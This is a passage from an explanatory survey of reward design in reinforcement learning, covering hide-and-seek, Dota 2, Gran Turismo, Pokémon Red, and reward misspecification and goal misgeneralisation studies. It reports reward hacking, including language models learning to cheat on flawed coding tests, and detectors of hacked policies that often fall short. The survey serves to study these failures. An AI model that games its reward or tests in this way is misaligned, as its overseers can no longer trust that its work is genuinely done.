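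Nobody has tested the model on the robot runs described above. Geodesic offered it as an aid to intuition about language models, including the reasons behind their actions, and stressed that it proves nothing about them. The model is consistent with the finding that the policy's starting behaviour matters, but that finding has other possible explanations, such as small starting weights helping the agent to explore.

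To use the model for prediction, a designer would need to know each behaviour's probability at the start of training. This is easy to state for three actions, but a robot behaviour such as running upright is a long sequence of movements that an untrained policy almost never produces, so its starting probability is too small to measure.

### Scores without behaviour

Almost all of these results are scores, which can be misleading about what an agent does. Henderson and colleagues give an example from Swimmer, a task in which a simulated body has to propel itself through a liquid. An agent can get stuck curling up and flailing, which earns a return of about 130. On a graph, its score rises and levels off as if it had learned to swim, and only a video shows that it hasn't. For comparison, PPO agents averaged 107 on this task and TRPO agents 214.

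Two peaks in the distribution of scores suggest that the agents learned at least two kinds of behaviour, but agents within a single narrow peak may also behave differently, since different policies can earn the same score. Two agents that behave the same way may also have very different scores if one learned faster, particularly when the score is averaged over all of training.

To measure behaviour, researchers would have to count specific events, as Tampuu and colleagues did in *Pong*. They could count how often an agent falls, for example, or how often it pushes off with each leg. They have to choose what to count separately for each task, which is harder for 59 tasks than for one. Omi and colleagues have published all their trained policies with the settings and scores, so other researchers could at least run those agents again and record what they do.

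## Hide-and-seek, Dota 2 and Gran Turismo: rewards and settings in large game-playing agents

Researchers can repeat a simulated-robot run hundreds of times, but one run of a large game-playing agent can take months. The teams that build such agents usually have only a few full runs to learn from. They have watched those runs closely, so their papers describe how both behaviour and scores changed during training.

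### Six strategies from a win-or-lose reward

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a hide-and-seek game in which one to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated physical space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 40%, the seekers cannot move and nobody gets a reward. On each later step, every hider gets 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Agents get no reward for using boxes or ramps.

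The agents trained with PPO and self-play, which means that they played against copies of themselves. Six strategies appeared in turn:

| Strategy | Total games played before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Present early on |
| Hiders build forts out of boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts | About 100 million |
| Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | About 110 million |
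| Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the forts | About 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. The fifth works because an agent can move itself even when it is not on the ground. A seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs onto the box, grabs it from above and moves, carrying the box along. Checking the reward alone would not have revealed this loophole, because it is in the rules of movement and finding it would have required asking what happens when an agent grabs the object it is standing on.

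Some hiders left the play area, shielding themselves with boxes. This is easier to foresee from the reward, since a hider far away earns as much as one in a fort. The researchers set a penalty of −10 for going too far outside the area, which cancels the reward for ten steps of staying hidden, but they do not state whether it applied when the hiders ran off.

The hiders also surprised the researchers in a variant where they had to protect food from the seekers. Before play began, they pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in, instead of building the large fort around the food that the researchers had expected. By default, hiders received a small penalty for coming near the outer wall later in the game. Removing the penalty halved the training needed for the trick to appear. Applying it for the whole game doubled the training needed, and the hiders then pushed the seekers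 with a long box so that they could stay near the centre.

In another variant, food kept reappearing at random places in a central square, and hiders could eat it only while hidden. When the square was a sixth or a fifth as wide as the play area, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square. When the square was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

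In hide-and-seek, the later strategies appeared only when the batch size was large enough. With the default of 64,000 short stretches of play per update, the agents needed about 132 million games to learn to lock the ramps away. Halving the batch size hardly changed that number, but runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 never converged. When the training games were less varied, with one agent per team and no walls, only two strategies appeared, and the hiders carried boxes around as shields.

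The agents' progress was hard to judge from their reward. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams did not have time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked.

### The reward list for Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base. A match takes about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps for an agent that acts 7.5 times a second. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, an agent trained with PPO and self-play that beat the world champions in April 2019.

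A win comes too late in a match to guide early learning, so the team also rewarded events that players generally consider good. It wrote the list at the start of the project, from its members' knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. These are some of the rewards:

| Event | Reward | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Whole team |
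| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 | One hero |
| Change in health, as a share of the maximum | 2 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |

A kill still earns a positive reward overall despite the −0.6 in this list, because it also brings gold and experience, which are rewarded separately. Someone who read only the list might expect the agents to avoid killing enemies. The list also gives a larger reward for a barracks than for winning the match, but every reward except the one for winning shrinks by 40% per ten minutes of play, so after 45 minutes a barracks is worth about 0.6 and a win is still worth 5. The team added this rule because heroes grow much stronger during a match, and the agents would otherwise have learned mainly from its last part. The team also subtracted the opponents' average reward from each hero's reward, so that one side's gain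 was always the other's loss.

To see how much the full list of rewards mattered, Berner and colleagues trained a smaller agent on wins and losses alone. They measured skill on a scale where a random player scores 0, a hand-written program about 105 and the agent that beat the champions 254. A difference of 8.3 points means the better player wins about 80% of the time. The smaller agent reached 155, which surprised them, though it learned much more slowly than with the full list. It played the opening less well but learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the match.

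The full list of rewards did not exactly match the aim of winning. While looking for a fault, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Berner and colleagues believe that training had missed this improvement because the change left the total reward about the same.

### Team spirit and the time horizon

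With five heroes on a team, the designers also had to decide whose successes each hero should learn from. They used a setting called team spirit, written τ. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

Suppose one hero earns a reward of 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, so the team average is 0.2. At τ = 0, the hero keeps the whole reward. At τ = 0.3, it receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.2.

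Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted τ = 1, because only the team's success counts in Dota 2. But sharing rewards fully makes it harder for each hero to learn from its own actions, as in the game Clean Up. In small test runs, agents with τ = 0 were the fastest to reach skill levels up to about 125, and agents with τ = 0.5 were the fastest to reach 150 and 175. The researchers expected τ = 1 to be best later on but did not test this.

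The OpenAI Five team expressed the discount factor γ as a time horizon by converting the usual 1/(1−γ) steps into game time, at 0.133 seconds per step. At γ = 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes, and a reward five minutes away counts for about 19% of its value. With a 14-minute horizon, the longest that OpenAI Five used, the same reward counts for 70%. To test the setting, the team took an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued training it with several longer ones. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the version it started from, up to the longest tested (6 to 12 minutes), though each further increase helped less. The team started from a skilled agent because they expected only skilled agents to plan far ahead, so the result may not apply to the start of training.

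### Changing settings during a ten-month run

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five in a single run from June 2018 to April 2019. About every two weeks, the team changed something about the game, the network or what the agent could observe and do, and then continued training the same agent, a procedure it called surgery. For example, when the team added a new input, it set the weights of the new connections to zero, so the enlarged network at first behaved exactly like the old one.

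Adding a new action was riskier. The team gave the agents control of "buyback", which brings a dead hero back into play, all at once, and at first they misused it. They then adapted their whole strategy to games in which everybody misused it, and their skill fell. The team learned to introduce such changes in a slowly growing share of the training games, and to go back if skill dropped.

Testing every hyperparameter separately would have cost too much, so the team tried many changes in the main run, usually when progress had levelled off, and reversed those that did not help. In the last days before a tournament in August 2018, the team changed the learning rate repeatedly, and the agent lost both its games. Berner and colleagues concluded that human intuition, especially under time pressure, is not the best way to choose hyperparameters.

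Afterwards they trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and network. It followed a simpler schedule with changes to only four settings:

| Setting | OpenAI Five | Rerun | Day of change in Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team spirit | 0.3 to 1.0 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 13 |
| Time horizon | 60 to 840 seconds | 180 to 360 seconds | 20 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 to 0.001 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 33 |
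| Learning rate | Varied between 0.00005 and 0.000001 | 0.00005 to 0.000005 | 42 |

Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the computing used for OpenAI Five, and it won over 98% of its games against the final version. The older agent had therefore levelled off well below what the same kind of network could reach. Some late adjustments, such as raising the horizon from 360 to 840 seconds, were also unnecessary. The result does not show which earlier changes had held the older agent back, because Rerun's whole training history was different.

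Unlike the first run's agents, Rerun's agents got worse when they began to use Divine Rapier, an item that falls to the ground when its owner dies and that either team can then pick up. Rerun kept improving once the designers banned the item. In the first run, they had added the Rapier after raising team spirit to 1. Berner and colleagues suspect that when heroes shared less of their rewards, the Rapier made each hero's reward too erratic to learn from. If so, two runs with the same rewards and the same final rules can differ because of the order in which the designers introduced them.

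### Gran Turismo: neither reckless nor timid

The designers of the Dota 2 agent could measure success by counting wins, but a racing driver must also behave towards other drivers in ways that human judges accept. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent that Sony AI trained with a variant of SAC to race in Gran Turismo Sport.

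In Gran Turismo, the main reward was for progress along the track. With that reward alone, an agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow it rather than risk a collision. The team added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it, which stopped agents from collecting extra reward by passing the same car repeatedly before any had learned to do so. Making gains and losses cancel in this way is the idea behind potential-based shaping.

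Collisions were harder to penalise because the game reports contact between cars but not who caused it, and the judges' rules are ambiguous. Wurman and colleagues first tried to penalise the agent according to its share of the blame. As they modelled blame more precisely, the judges and test drivers increasingly found the resulting agents much too aggressive. The team then penalised every collision, whoever caused it, and added a penalty for hitting a car from behind, which grew with the square of the difference in speed.

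On the fastest track, Sarthe, this was not enough, and a larger penalty for all collisions made the agent very timid. The team instead added a penalty only for certain collisions, such as hitting a car from behind or from the side on a straight. When they later removed parts of the collision penalties, the agents became notably more aggressive.

The choice of opponents had similar effects. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, and those trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive. Agents trained only against copies of themselves were unprepared for humans, who may brake slightly earlier than the agents would. The final training therefore used a mix of earlier agents and built-in drivers as opponents.

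Speed was much more predictable than manners. On one track, all 15 seeds produced agents that lapped faster than the best humans, although most took about 10 days and the slowest took 25. But racing skills kept fluctuating after the overall performance had levelled off, and one saved version might pass better than the next while handling a difficult corner worse. The team chose its final agent in several rounds:

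1. It ran each saved version in a race and discarded those with poor lap times or too many collisions.
2. It tested the rest on set situations, such as the start, and a committee reviewed the scores and videos.
3. The versions that the committee selected raced against each other in pairs.
4. The best of them raced against human test drivers, whose opinions counted in the final decision.

GT Sophy lost its first team race against top drivers in July 2021 by 86 points to 70. After changes to the network, training, rewards and opponents, it won the October rematch by 104 to 52. For the Sarthe race, its developers used one version for the first 2,100 metres and then a more competitive one. Even so, one of its four cars collided with a human driver in the first set of bends and fell to last place before recovering to win. GT Sophy also received two penalties for excessive contact.

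The agent's remaining weakness was that it overtook at the first opportunity on a straight, sometimes leaving its opponent enough room to pass it again. The discount factor may have contributed. At 0.9896 per action and ten actions a second, it reduces a reward ten seconds away to about 35% of its value. If the reward is 1 for passing and −1 for being passed, then passing now and losing the place ten seconds later is worth 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, while waiting ten seconds and then passing for good is worth only 0.35.

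### Healing and exploring in Pokémon Red

In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Pleines, Addis and colleagues trained PPO agents on a 1996 role-playing game in which the player explores a large map and fights battles with a team of creatures. The agent got 2 points for each event, such as winning an important battle, and 0.005 for each new square it visited. It also got points for its creatures' levels, and up to 2.5 for restoring a creature to full health.

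The healing reward counted gains in health but not losses, so every round of damage and healing earned points. In Dota 2, the health reward counted changes in both directions. A designer could have spotted the difference by adding up the rewards for one round, as in the example of the agent that steps towards its goal and back. Whether an agent found this loop depended on its first creature. Agents that started with Squirtle mostly avoided it, but those that started with Bulbasaur learned to fight a wild creature that drained their health while they drained its health, which kept battles going almost endlessly. The Bulbasaur agents healed about 399 times per episode, compared with 13 for the Squirtle agents, and never reached Cerulean City, which 85% of the Squirtle agents reached.

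Removing the healing reward let 26% of the Bulbasaur agents reach the city. But agents no longer visited the healing centres, so after a defeat they had to walk back from the start of the game. The share of Squirtle agents that beat Misty, the second major opponent, also fell from 27% to 7%.

Agents did worse when the reward for exploring was removed or made much larger. Without it, they stayed near the start and visited about 35 squares. When Pleines and colleagues made it ten times larger, the agents avoided battles and menus to save time for walking, and only 4% beat Brock, the first major opponent. The agents also explored less, visiting about 3,300 squares compared with 4,300, probably because completed events lengthen an episode and open up new parts of the map.

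When agents could choose their first creature, they consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock. Charmander was one step closer. At γ = 0.997, delaying the 2 points for choosing by one step reduces their discounted value by 0.006. Brock is more than 3,000 steps away, so the 2 points for beating him are worth only about 0.0002 when the agent chooses. That reward alone would not justify the extra step, even for a creature guaranteed to beat him. Anyone who knew the reward, the discount factor and the rough distances could have done this calculation before training.

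The effect of the reward for levels would have been harder to predict. Agents trained without it reached almost the same highest level (27.45 instead of 27.52) and completed slightly more of the game, though the difference is within the spread between runs. Pleines and colleagues suggest that the event rewards already led agents into enough battles.

### How much the teams predicted

The teams were fairly good at choosing what to reward. OpenAI kept its initial list of rewards for Dota 2 throughout the project, and Sony's symmetrical passing bonus prevented agents from profiting by repeatedly losing and regaining a position. The teams were much worse at predicting how agents would earn those rewards. They probably predicted correctly more often than the published record shows, because researchers rarely write down an expectation that turns out to be correct.

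Some settings also had effects that Berner and colleagues did not expect. They had thought slightly outdated training data would do little harm, but a delay of a few minutes, in a run lasting months, slowed learning significantly. They had hoped a batch eight times as large would make early training eight times as fast, but it was about 2.5 times as fast.

Developers therefore controlled behaviour mostly by watching agents and adjusting their training. This worked best for GT Sophy, whose team had judges and skilled drivers to identify problems. It is harder when nobody has time to watch. Pleines and colleagues did not review their thousands of episodes by hand or analyse which items and moves the agents used, so those agents may have had habits that the published measures don't show.

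When developers change a reward to correct a behaviour, they are predicting the effect of the change, and they can be wrong. At one stage the Dota 2 agents kept all five heroes together on one of the map's three main paths, which won fights but gave up the resources on the other two. The team assigned heroes to paths and penalised them by 0.15 for each second spent elsewhere. The team later compared training with and without these assignments and found that they made little difference.

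## Traffic, epidemic and flying simulations: sudden changes as agents grow more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether a team that has seen an agent behave well can expect a more capable one, trained on the same reward, to behave the same way but better. They trained agents of varying capability on flawed proxy rewards and separately measured the true reward, meaning what the designer wanted.

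### Nine flawed rewards

The agents worked in four simulations. In a traffic simulator, they controlled a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In an epidemic simulator, they tightened, kept or loosened social-distancing rules in a city modelled on Austin, Texas. In a medical simulator, they chose insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the Atari game *Riverraid*, they flew a plane over a river and shot enemies.

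Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards, with three kinds of flaw:

- Wrong weights: the reward covers everything that matters, but in the wrong proportions. One traffic reward penalises lane changes too little.
- Wrong concept: the reward measures something else in place of what the designer wants, such as average speed in place of commute time.
- Wrong scope: the reward covers only part of the area or period that matters, such as the speed of cars near a highway merge.

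These experiments varied the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, whereas the study of *Gathering* and *Wolfpack* compared only two network sizes.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | Kind | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Sudden fall |
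| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Concept | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Counts speed only near the merge | Scope | Sudden fall |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Weights | No fall |
| Epidemic | Leaves out political cost | Concept | Sudden fall |
| *Riverraid* | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No fall |
| *Riverraid* | Penalises shooting | Concept | No fall |
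| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Concept | Gradual fall |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those it fell suddenly at a certain network size, where the agents also began to behave differently. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

In the epidemic simulation, for example, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but early restrictions may be politically damaging, which the proxy reward didn't account for.

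The insulin case is more debatable. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive overall. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure from the viewpoint of a patient who cannot afford the treatment. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later reversed the roles in the same simulator, so that health was the true reward and the cost of insulin dominated the proxy.

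Pan and colleagues also tested three other forms of capability, each in one simulation. With the *Riverraid* reward that undervalues smooth movement, longer training raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it. In the traffic simulation, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. In the epidemic simulation, more testing of the population gave the agent better information but slightly lowered the true reward.

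### The car that never merges

The clearest case is a traffic simulation in which cars join a highway from an on-ramp. The designer wants short commutes but rewards the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their car on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed, because most of the cars were on the highway and no longer had to slow down, but the people stuck on the ramp never arrived.

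Average speed can rise even as the average journey takes longer. Suppose that nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with 1 km to go. If the tenth car merges, all ten drive at 60 km/h and arrive after a minute. If it stops, the others drive at 80 km/h and arrive after 45 seconds, and the average speed while they are driving is (9 × 80 + 0)/10 = 72 km/h. But if the tenth car is still waiting after ten minutes, the average journey has already taken 1.7 minutes, and after an hour it has taken 6.7 minutes.

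Stopping raises the average speed only when few cars are stuck. If three of the ten cars were stuck on the ramp, the average would be 56 km/h, and merging would be better under both measures.

A designer who thought of a car that stops instead of merging could do this calculation before training. The calculation would not show how large a network has to be before agents start stopping, because stopping was the better policy under this reward at every network size, but small networks did not learn it.

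A gradual gain in skill can produce a sudden change of behaviour. Suppose that merging gives an average speed of 60 km/h at any network size, while stopping gives a fraction $c$ of a possible 72 km/h, depending on the agent's skill. Stopping is better when $72c > 60$, or $c$ is above about 0.83. As larger networks raise $c$ from 0.5 to 0.8, the agent still does best by merging, so neither the average speed nor the commute time changes. At 0.85 the agent stops its car, which raises the average speed by about 1 km/h but makes the commute time far worse. Someone who had tested only the smaller agents would have seen no sign of this change in either measure.

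This is only one possible explanation. Standing still does not seem harder than merging, and the experiment does not show what the larger networks could do that the smaller ones could not.

### Flawed rewards that did no harm

In *Riverraid*, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. For most agents, the proxy and the true reward rose together, because larger networks steered better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. A designer might have expected better training on this proxy to lower the score, since the game also gives points for destroying enemies.

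Some agents instead exploited a simulator bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the game continues. The plane survives without shooting, so the proxy reward is high. Someone who compared the two rewards without running the agents would have missed both results, because one depended on how the game awards points for survival and the other on a programming error.

The kind of flaw in a proxy reward is a weak hint about whether the true reward will fall. It fell for one of the four proxies with wrong weights and for three of the four with a wrong concept, but nine rewards are too few to establish a rule.

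### Why the correlation was misleading

A designer might test a proxy by checking whether it correlates with the true reward. Pan and colleagues did this with 30 rollouts from agents early in training and 30 from fully trained ones. In most of the cases where the true reward fell, the correlation was positive, and it was lower for the trained agents but still high. The exception was the highway merge with average speed as the proxy, where the correlation was negative.

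Yet Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation for the same proxy when the cars followed a standard model of human driving. So the correlation depends on which policy produces the rollouts. In ordinary traffic, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, and the rollouts almost never include a car that stops on a ramp forever.

Laidlaw and colleagues based a definition of reward hacking on this. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward under some base policy, such as human driving. Hacking occurs when training on such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy. In their traffic experiment, the true reward after this training was about 25 times as negative as under the base policy.

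They also proved a limit on how much can go wrong. Let $r$ be the correlation under the base policy, and measure each gain over that policy in standard deviations of the reward. Then

$$\text{true gain} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. It is 0 if the two policies are identical in these respects. With $r$ = 0.8 and $\chi^2$ = 4, the amount subtracted is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so a proxy gain of 2 guarantees a true gain of at least 1. With $\chi^2$ = 100, the amount subtracted is 6, and the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any true gain. A car that waits forever is in a situation that the base policy almost never reaches, so $\chi^2$ is very large even if the correlation looked good.

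### Comparing a new policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. For each task they chose a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network with an acceptable true reward. A detector then compared the trusted policy's action probabilities with a new policy's at each step, and rated the new policy as more suspicious the more the two differed. Two detectors averaged the differences over a rollout, one using Jensen-Shannon distance and the other Hellinger distance. A third used the range of the Hellinger distances.

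They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing scores 50% on average, and a perfect detector scores 100%. For example, 3 bad policies and 7 acceptable ones make 21 pairs, and a detector that orders 17 of them correctly scores 81%.

| Task | Average, Jensen-Shannon | Average, Hellinger | Range, Hellinger |
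|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, wrong scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, wrong concept | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, wrong concept | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The range detector was the best on the epidemic task and the worst on the merge task whose reward had the wrong scope. A designer who did not know what was wrong with the reward therefore could not have known which detector to use.

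One weakness of these detectors is that they compare actions, not consequences. A car waiting for a gap and a car that will never merge both stand still, so they look the same at any one moment. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy in the insulin simulator that gave only slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at each step, yet the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

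They therefore compared the situations the policies reach. A second network learns to tell the two policies' rollouts apart, and the agent loses reward during training for straying from the trusted policy. The table gives the true reward with each kind of penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
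| Trusted policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, penalty for different actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, penalty for different situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented disaster, but only the one that includes situations improved on the trusted policy in all three simulations. These results use the best penalty strength, which a designer could not have chosen this way without knowing the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, staying close to the trusted policy also gave up most of the possible improvement.

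These experiments confirm that agents can hack such proxies. They do not confirm that the change comes suddenly at a certain network size, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not vary network size. They had also tuned the hyperparameters so that agents would hack the proxy when no penalty was applied. Nobody seems to have published a failed replication of the original experiments.

### Foreseeing the threshold

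Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from weaker agents will not catch every case. Later theory helps explain why thresholds exist. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a highly capable agent that maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. They call its performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold $v$, which is at most what an agent with no knowledge of its environment would achieve. To avoid catastrophe, the reward must contain at least this much information about the designer's wishes:

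$$\text{bits} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\left(v\log_2\frac{v}{u} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-u}\right)$$

Here $u$ is roughly the value of optimising an arbitrary reward, and $p$ is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over possible environments. With $v$ = 0.5 and $u$ = 0.01, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. The reward then needs about 290 kilobytes of information if $p$ is one in a million, which a designer could easily supply, but about 290 gigabytes if $p$ is one in a trillion. Marklund and colleagues argue that in complex environments $p$ is so small that supplying enough information is impractical.

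The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A version for groups of similar outcomes still requires the groups to be independent, and in real preferences they are not. Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, which holds that, under mild conditions, some combination of a capability limit and an imperfect reward does better than an uninformed agent. This fits the small networks that merged into traffic, but it does not give the right limit for a particular system.

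As an agent trains on a proxy reward, the true reward often rises and then falls, in some language-model experiments along a smooth curve. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a rule for stopping training before the fall. The rule treats the two rewards as directions in space, and the designer must know an upper limit on the angle between them. It stops training before any true reward within that angle of the proxy could fall, so it may stop while the actual true reward is still rising. A positive correlation between the two rewards in ordinary traffic would not be enough to set the limit.

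*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts the training step at which a language model will cheat on coding tests in at least half of its attempts. A model that cheated more before training did not always reach this point sooner. The simulator learned from ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters how each update changes the chances of correct and cheating answers. For eight training plans with a model of 4 billion parameters, it predicted the median step at which cheating reached half of attempts with an error of 11.3%. It needs the same pool of problems and a detector for the cheating, so it can forecast when use of a known loophole will become common but cannot discover a new one.

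Some warning signs appear only once training has begun. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, regularly showed cheating solutions to a coding model and asked it whether they were correct, whether the flawed tests would accept them, and why. The share of solutions on which the model scored highly for all three answers passed 35% about 40 steps before cheating became frequent. Among versions of the model that still cheated less than 5% of the time, those with high scores cheated in 37% of attempts 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores.

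An agent will not necessarily learn to use a loophole, even a known one. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to use reinforcement learning to make Qwen 3 language models learn to exploit loopholes. The researchers made little progress and switched to training models directly on examples of exploits. Even then, the 4-billion-parameter model failed to find many types of exploit.

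## The maze and the coin: what agents do outside their training levels

The agents in CoastRunners and the traffic simulation behaved badly because their rewards were flawed. An agent can also learn an unintended goal from a correct reward, if pursuing that goal earns the same reward in its training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this.

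### Running right or getting the coin

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

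In every training level, an agent that runs right and an agent that seeks the coin reach the coin at the same moment, so they get the same return at any discount factor. The reward therefore does not determine which goal an agent learns. That depends on which is easier for the network, and running right was apparently easier. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may have this result.

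Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the agent remains competent but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. To distinguish this from confusion, they compare how probable the behaviour is for an agent pursuing some goal and for a device following a fixed rule about what is in front of it. On a small grid, they calculated a 99.99% probability that a path straight to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and a 7% probability for random wandering. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

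Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. With this mixture, an agent that always ran right would lose at most 0.2 of the 10 points per level on average, so even a small penalty was enough. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level also did well with coins anywhere. Both remedies are easy to apply, but a designer has to suspect beforehand that the coin's position matters.

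### Which unintended goal an agent learns

A designer who notices the ambiguity still has to work out which goal the agent will learn. The CoinRun agents, for example, might have been running towards the end wall or seeking whatever earns reward, a possibility that matters more for language models. Langosco and colleagues tested the first idea by making the wall permeable. Agents reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time.

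A PPO agent includes a critic, which estimates the future reward from each situation and is used in training to judge actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. Someone relying on these estimates would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

Chance can also determine which goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that agents learn colour more readily than shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze and found a more complicated explanation. The network receives an image as separate amounts of red, green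 and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line by its red or its green component.

In one experiment, 100 agents differed only in their random seed. Most of them strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The apparent preference for colour or shape therefore depended largely on which colour component the agent had learned to use.

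Rare differences between agents can be easy to miss. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A designer who trained ten agents would have had about a 2% chance of seeing this preference.

### Written predictions about a maze agent

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes of up to 25×25 squares. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner even if the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese was placed within a larger area during training, agents reached it more often in new places, but they still tended to go to the corner unless that area was quite large.

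One of these agents, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares, became the subject of a public prediction exercise. Turner, Mini and Grietzer (2023), in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, asked readers to write down what they expected before seeing any results. They promised to publish the results whether or not these confirmed their own hunches. The questions included:

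- What will the agent do when the cheese is outside the training area?
- Which features of a maze will strongly affect whether it goes to the cheese?
- Does the network contain one goal that it plans towards, several goals that depend on the context, or something stranger?
- How much of the network's activity would someone have to edit by hand to send the agent to chosen places?

Most people who publicly answered the first question expected the agent to head for the top right and turn aside for cheese that was close enough. One respondent, who had already talked to the team, expected a sharp limit at about five squares. Another expected the agent to go straight to the cheese only in small mazes. A third thought that "the policy wanders" if the cheese is in the top-left or bottom-right corner.

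Opinions on the network's goals differed much more. Four respondents gave these probabilities:

| Respondent | One goal | Several goals | Something stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | Depends on the definition | 99% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| D | 80% | 15% | 5% |

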